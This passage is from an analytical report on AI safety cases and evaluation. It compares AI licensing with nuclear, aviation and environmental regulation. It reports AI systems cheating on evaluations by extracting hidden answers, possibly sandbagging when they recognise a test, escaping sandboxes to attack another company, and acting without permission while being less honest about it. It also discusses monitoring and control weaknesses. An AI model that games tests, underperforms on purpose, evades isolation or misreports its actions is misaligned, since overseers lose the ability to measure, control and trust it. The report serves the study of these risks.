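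A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. METR found that the model cheated to raise its score, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. But a system that can recognise a test could also deliberately underperform. The trials would then no longer be independent, because a single decision by the system would determine all their results.

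This leaves some doubt that more testing cannot remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous system would recognise the test and fail every task. A dangerous system then has at least a 10 per cent chance of producing a clean record, whether the tester runs 3,000 trials or 3 million. A regulator who began with even odds that the system was dangerous could never lower that probability below about 9 per cent. The 10 per cent is only an assumption, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the real figure. Kaur makes the general point that if the system's behaviour in the whole test depends on a single strategy, all the results together can carry no more information than that strategy does. METR adds that it might become more worried if future systems misbehaved much less in tests, since they could have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release cannot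 settle the matter.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Even on a well-run test, a system's high score on questions about laboratory work doesn't show whether a novice with access to it can do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet without AI, while the other had the internet and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

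For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent nine times in ten would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

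Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent, against 55 per cent) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

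The trial is better evidence that test scores predict this kind of harm poorly. The same systems had outscored experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory they often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. A panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records also did badly, predicting success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Clymer and colleagues' risk model depends on estimates of this kind.

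Part of the shortfall may be another elicitation gap, this time among the users. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the system to examine. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project.

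Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a much larger effect. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as they were with the internet alone. The figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The two findings are compatible, because writing a workable plan is a different task from carrying it out in the lab. A developer who wants to bound the harm has to know which of these tasks is holding novices back, and that may change as the systems improve. The newest system in the biology trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, and developers have released several generations since.

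### A doubling time that kept falling

AISI tracks progress in cyber ability with a time horizon, the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Under the token cap, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

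The revision changes forecasts a lot. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about 45 minutes after a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. After two years, the second forecast is more than four times the first. A developer that had used the slower trend to set its safety margin in November would have used up that margin much sooner than planned.

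AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any one system by leaving systems out one at a time. The doubling time moved only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range describes how well the curve fits past data. The estimate AISI had made three months earlier fell outside it, and the next two systems departed from the curve altogether. AISI says the curve is not a prediction, but a developer who needs to know what its system's successor will be able to do in six months has little else to go on.

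A new version of the same system can also overturn a test result. After AISI had reported on Mythos Preview, it received a later version that, in three of ten attempts, completed a simulated attack no system had finished before.

Tests are also running short of tasks hard enough to measure the newest systems. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest systems solve nearly all the long tasks. Cheating can also make results uncertain. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public system it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete with 50 per cent reliability, therefore depends on how one scores the cheating.

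| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of around four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

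METR still concluded that the system could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, neither of which put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but METR needed the trend for evidence that the measurement could not provide, and AISI's experience shows how quickly a trend can break. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, although METR says that none changed.

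A shorter-range forecast has done better. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that small further improvements to similar systems were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from systems copying themselves beyond human control. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged that the prediction had held. This is only one case, it covers a small improvement, and METR was assessing its own prediction.

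### What a positive result can settle

Sampling error is the only error that evaluators can bound statistically today, and the bound holds only for the kinds of task, prompts and tools in the test. Larger randomised trials, if funded, could bound the difference between test results and real-world effects for one generation of systems and one kind of user. They would have to be quick, because eight weeks in a laboratory and six months of analysis and writing is longer than some systems stay current. Nobody can yet put an upper limit on the elicitation gap, the difference between what a system does in a test and what it is capable of, particularly if the system may recognise the test. Forecast error has no reliable bound because the record of past forecasts is short and the trend has changed within it.

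These weaknesses matter far less when a test finds the capability, because too small a budget, poor tools and deliberate underperformance can hide a capability but cannot create one. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure wrongly reports a success 1 per cent of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by 100, however rarely the system displays it. The evaluator still has to check that the success is real. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, would have inflated its score if METR had accepted it.

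Systems sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability outside the test itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's systems got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. They used a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident showed that such systems could attack a real company, so no confidence interval was needed to establish that.

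A positive result can justify stricter safeguards immediately, and governments can act on a rough trend without knowing the doubling time. AISI uses its figures to help the British government prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre's published advice on using AI to find software flaws before attackers do is sound whether the horizon doubles every four months or every eight.

Negative results are most useful when they fall far below the threshold. AISI says that confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protection. If the threshold is 50 and a system scores 5, the testers could have missed much of its ability and still be right to call it safe for now, but if it scores 45, a slightly better prompt could prove them wrong.

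## Which licensing methods carry over to AI safety cases?

Regulators can defend a licence despite unquantified errors when the design stays fixed, the hazards are known from long experience, the barriers fail independently, and someone other than the applicant decides whether to grant it. Few of these conditions fully hold for advanced AI systems, though several have workable substitutes.

### The case for borrowing from other industries

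AISI favours safety cases because AI developers work in different ways and change their methods quickly. A safety case lets each developer argue from its own system and safeguards, without waiting for a rule that fits them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and that companies and governments could adopt them for AI.

AISI said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of the time, because too much depended on unsolved research problems. It also said that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence without a separate argument that the team was skilled and motivated. AISI still expected many lessons to carry over even if the details changed, and wanted to start work on safety cases early.

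OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a system practises tasks and gets rewards for success.) Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

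*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's checks on training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi doubts that these measures would be enough but thinks they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

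### Is there a fixed design to license?

A reactor licence covers one plant, and the owner has to report significant changes to the safety analysis. AI developers change their systems far more often. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the newer system was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been a poor guide to how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

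An AI system's use isn't fixed either, because users connect it to new tools and give it new kinds of work. A regulator could approve a named version with stated tools and a stated group of users, and require a new review when any of these changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian law, already covers some internal uses as well as public releases. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

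The second trigger matters more. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.4 times between six-monthly reviews. Neither trigger helps once a developer has published a system's files, since anyone can then modify a copy.

### Where would the list of hazards come from?

Reactor engineers can draw on decades of accidents and near misses. For advanced AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it is still unclear which hazardous events a safety case should cover, or who should choose them. One influential framework counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. But a system trained towards a slightly wrong goal might do little damage in one setting and a great deal in another, so a severity threshold can exclude a hazard even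 though its cause is still present.

They suggest using a hazard log instead, a running record of each hazard and what has to be done about it. AI developers already publish much of the raw material in test results and safety reports. OpenAI's guidelines would add tamper-proof records of agents' actions and public findings after serious incidents. Such a log can grow quickly because new systems appear every few months, but it will still lag behind the newest system, which may have capabilities that no earlier system had.

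### Perplexity as a scale for the margin

In the river example, the prediction, the legal limit and the level that harms people are all in micrograms per litre, so anyone can see how much room is left. AI tests each have their own scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

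perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th piece before seeing it. A model that assigns every correct piece a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower it.

A model's perplexity depends on how it divides the text. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. If one splits the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 2,000, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2², or 4, although neither predicts the passage better. Developers could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character on an agreed text that none of them had used in training.

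Other weaknesses are harder to repair. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't check them. Pachocki also did not say where the first limit should be, and perplexity alone can't show how close a system is to causing harm.

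Perplexity may still work as a tripwire. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that at the first limit, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor the system's behaviour. Perplexity and other tests would then determine when developers must provide this evidence, but the evidence itself would be about monitoring. The NRC similarly asks for more evidence as a result approaches its guideline.

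### Isolation failed in July and again in September

Simulating a reactor accident on a computer harms nobody. AI developers have tended to assume that their tests are harmless too, because the system runs in an isolated environment. That assumption proved wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

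Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions that OpenAI announced in August. But on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Two incidents at one company show that a safety case can't take isolation for granted, though they don't give a failure rate or show that isolation never works. A breach can harm outsiders. It can also spoil the test, because if the system gets outside help, the results no longer reflect only its own ability. Developers therefore need permission before the riskiest training and tests as well as before release, which is a strong point in favour of OpenAI's September proposal.

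OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing (running a system in a closed environment). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, trains them to behave well and limits what each system may do. As with reactor barriers, this defence in depth adds little protection if the layers share a weakness.

There is particular reason to expect the barriers around an AI system to share weaknesses. A system that becomes better at finding flaws in a sandbox may also become better at getting past the monitor. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and related models may share blind spots. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet through all the barriers, which is more informative than testing each barrier alone. Adding a different kind of barrier would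 also help, as it did at Fukushima, where the surviving generator did not need seawater.

### A system that can recognise a test

Some products, unlike a steel pipe, behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers measured much higher emissions on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. The equivalent for AI is to monitor the system in real use. A developer can do this only after letting some people use the system, which favours a small first release.

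OpenAI's guidelines are meant to catch the problem earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to make it look harmless. These measures depend on the reasoning staying readable and honest, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable.

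Feakins and colleagues would rely less on how a system behaves in tests. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. For AI, evidence from development can support test results but can't yet replace them. Engineers can calculate how a thicker blade changes an engine's strength, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a training method changes a system's conduct. According to AISI, they also strongly disagree about whether capable systems would try to subvert safety methods.

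### Scoring forecasts and stopping in time

Cooke's method of weighting experts needs questions with known answers. There are plenty about AI capabilities but none about AI catastrophes. If a developer released four systems a year and published 90 per cent ranges for 20 test scores before finishing each one, outsiders could check 80 forecasts a year. The errors would be linked, because one unexpectedly strong system could score outside all 20 ranges, but the record would still be much better than repository experts will ever have.

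Forecasts of harm would still not be checked against outcomes, and using a formula to combine experts' doubts doesn't solve this. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

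Of these conditions, timing is where AI compares best with a repository. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家 reports that a stop order ends further output from research systems within 35 seconds. Under the September guidelines, an unanswered priority alert pauses training automatically, much as a tenth exception raises a bank's capital requirement. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

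OpenAI set these targets after a failure. Its technical report on the July incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Fast shutdown also cannot retract published files or stop a user from carrying out a dangerous plan months after receiving it.

### Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

The best-known criticism of safety cases is in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. The inquiry examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Leaking fuel met a hot pipe and caught fire, and all 14 people aboard died.

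Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the manufacturers took four years to write the Nimrod's safety case, and that few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. The safety case left about 40 per cent of the risks open or dealt with them badly, including the one that killed the crew. It did not cover the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel was close to great heat. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

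Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a broader objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011) and summarised it on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson 2014, *NYTimes*). She argued that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reading the argument biases reviewers the same way. A regulator also can't be an expert in every type of argument an applicant might choose. She doubted that the United States would pay for enough reviewers. Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Civil aviation, which had one of the best safety records, relied on prescribed procedures rather than safety cases.

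*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by a former British offshore regulator, finds no support for Leveson's claim that industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson also thinks she gave Nimrod too much weight. He thinks the remedy for confirmation bias is a strong regulator that challenges the argument, as in Britain and Australia. He also cites research in which some companies said they had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case.

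Leveson argued that a required process leaves no room for confirmation bias, because the applicant doesn't choose what to show. But someone still has to decide whether the process is sufficient. Another engineer on the list, Tracy White, complained that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps are enough.

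The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against several other criticisms but accept this one as credible. They also point out in *Safety Cases* that hardly anyone has tested whether the method makes systems safer.

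Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would not assume the system was safe, and he wanted the armed forces to write them with the crews' help. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

The two sides are closer on AI than they appear, because both prefer approaches that depend on things AI mostly lacks. Leveson prefers rules based on historical precedent, while Wilkinson relies on a strong regulator. A sensible compromise is to prescribe the parts that people already understand, such as tamper-proof records and response times for alerts, and to require a safety argument for the rest. OpenAI's dissenting report directly addresses confirmation bias, but it is a weak remedy as long as its author, the reviewers and the people with a veto all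 work for the company.

### Do AI safety cases ignore established practice?

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written arguments for the moment of release, which amount to claiming that the system is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

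They also find faults in how the safety cases are constructed. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, a claim about new kinds of attack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Another proposal suggests that the developer's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, when the reverse seems more likely. They conclude that if AI researchers take nothing from other industries, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use them for AI.

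Their own alternatives have limits, which they partly acknowledge. They expect mathematical proofs of correctness to fail on systems this complex. They also recommend the British principle that an owner should reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle is supposed to help when the possible harm is human extinction, where any probability at all seems to make the risk infinite. But no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so the principle works only once somebody gives the harm a finite weight, which is the judgement it was meant to avoid.

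AI researchers can reply that they never claimed to have finished safety cases. AISI presented its sketches as a way to find open problems and did not expect high confidence from them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that *Safety cases for frontier AI* briefly discusses the whole life of a system. Since their paper appeared in March 2026, OpenAI has moved part of the safety argument into training. Its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the safety reviews it described in November also apply before internal use and release. These changes address much of the complaint about timing. Linking evidence to claims is harder because it depends on scientific knowledge that nobody has yet.

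### Who can refuse permission?

The European Commission comes closest to having this power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, impose fines, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the public may already be exposed to an error by the time the Commission acts.

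The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with those duties, has the clearest terms on margins. Developers who sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. It should also reflect the accuracy of similar past assessments. These are largely the errors that calculation can't bound. The code doesn't set the margin's size, so the developer proposes it, as applicants propose their own risk measures under the NRC's Part 53.

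American developers face no comparable authority. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to obtain approval. Illinois has an audit law, but auditors can check whether a company did what it promised without having the power to license it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still presenting legislative proposals on 30 November.

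The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is not legally enforceable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but did not specify who would enforce them. For now, the person with the power to reject an American AI system is usually an executive of the company that built it.

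### Sorting the methods

Probabilistic risk assessment is the method that most clearly doesn't carry over to AI safety cases, because it needs parts with known failure rates and nobody can divide an AI system's behaviour into such parts. A partial calculation can still show which assumptions matter, as in the AISI model of safeguards, but its total doesn't measure risk.

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
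|---|---|---|
| Separate permission for training, internal use and release | Now | OpenAI already reviews its models in stages |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Now | Requires monitoring and a fixed deadline |
| Statistical bound from trials without a success | Now | Covers sampling error on the tested tasks only |
| Restriction on reasonable doubt | Now | Requires a rule, not better measurements |
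| Safety margin | With changes | Needs a common scale and an allowance for growth |
| Defence in depth | With changes | Developers must test the layers together |
| Hazard list | With changes | Must grow with each incident and each new system |
| Expert elicitation | With changes | Only forecasts of capability can be scored |
| Safety case | With changes | Must start before training and face an independent reviewer |
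| Probabilistic risk assessment | No | The parts have no known failure rates |
| Consensus model | No | Experts share no accepted model of how capability leads to harm |
| Long-term approval of one design | No | Systems and their tools change within months |

The rule of restricting an activity on reasonable doubt is the easiest to carry over to AI, but its effect is less certain there than in environmental law. A Dutch province that refuses a permit for a barn prevents that barn's emissions, but if a regulator stops one AI developer, a rival elsewhere may build a similar system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious developer would not fall behind its competitors.
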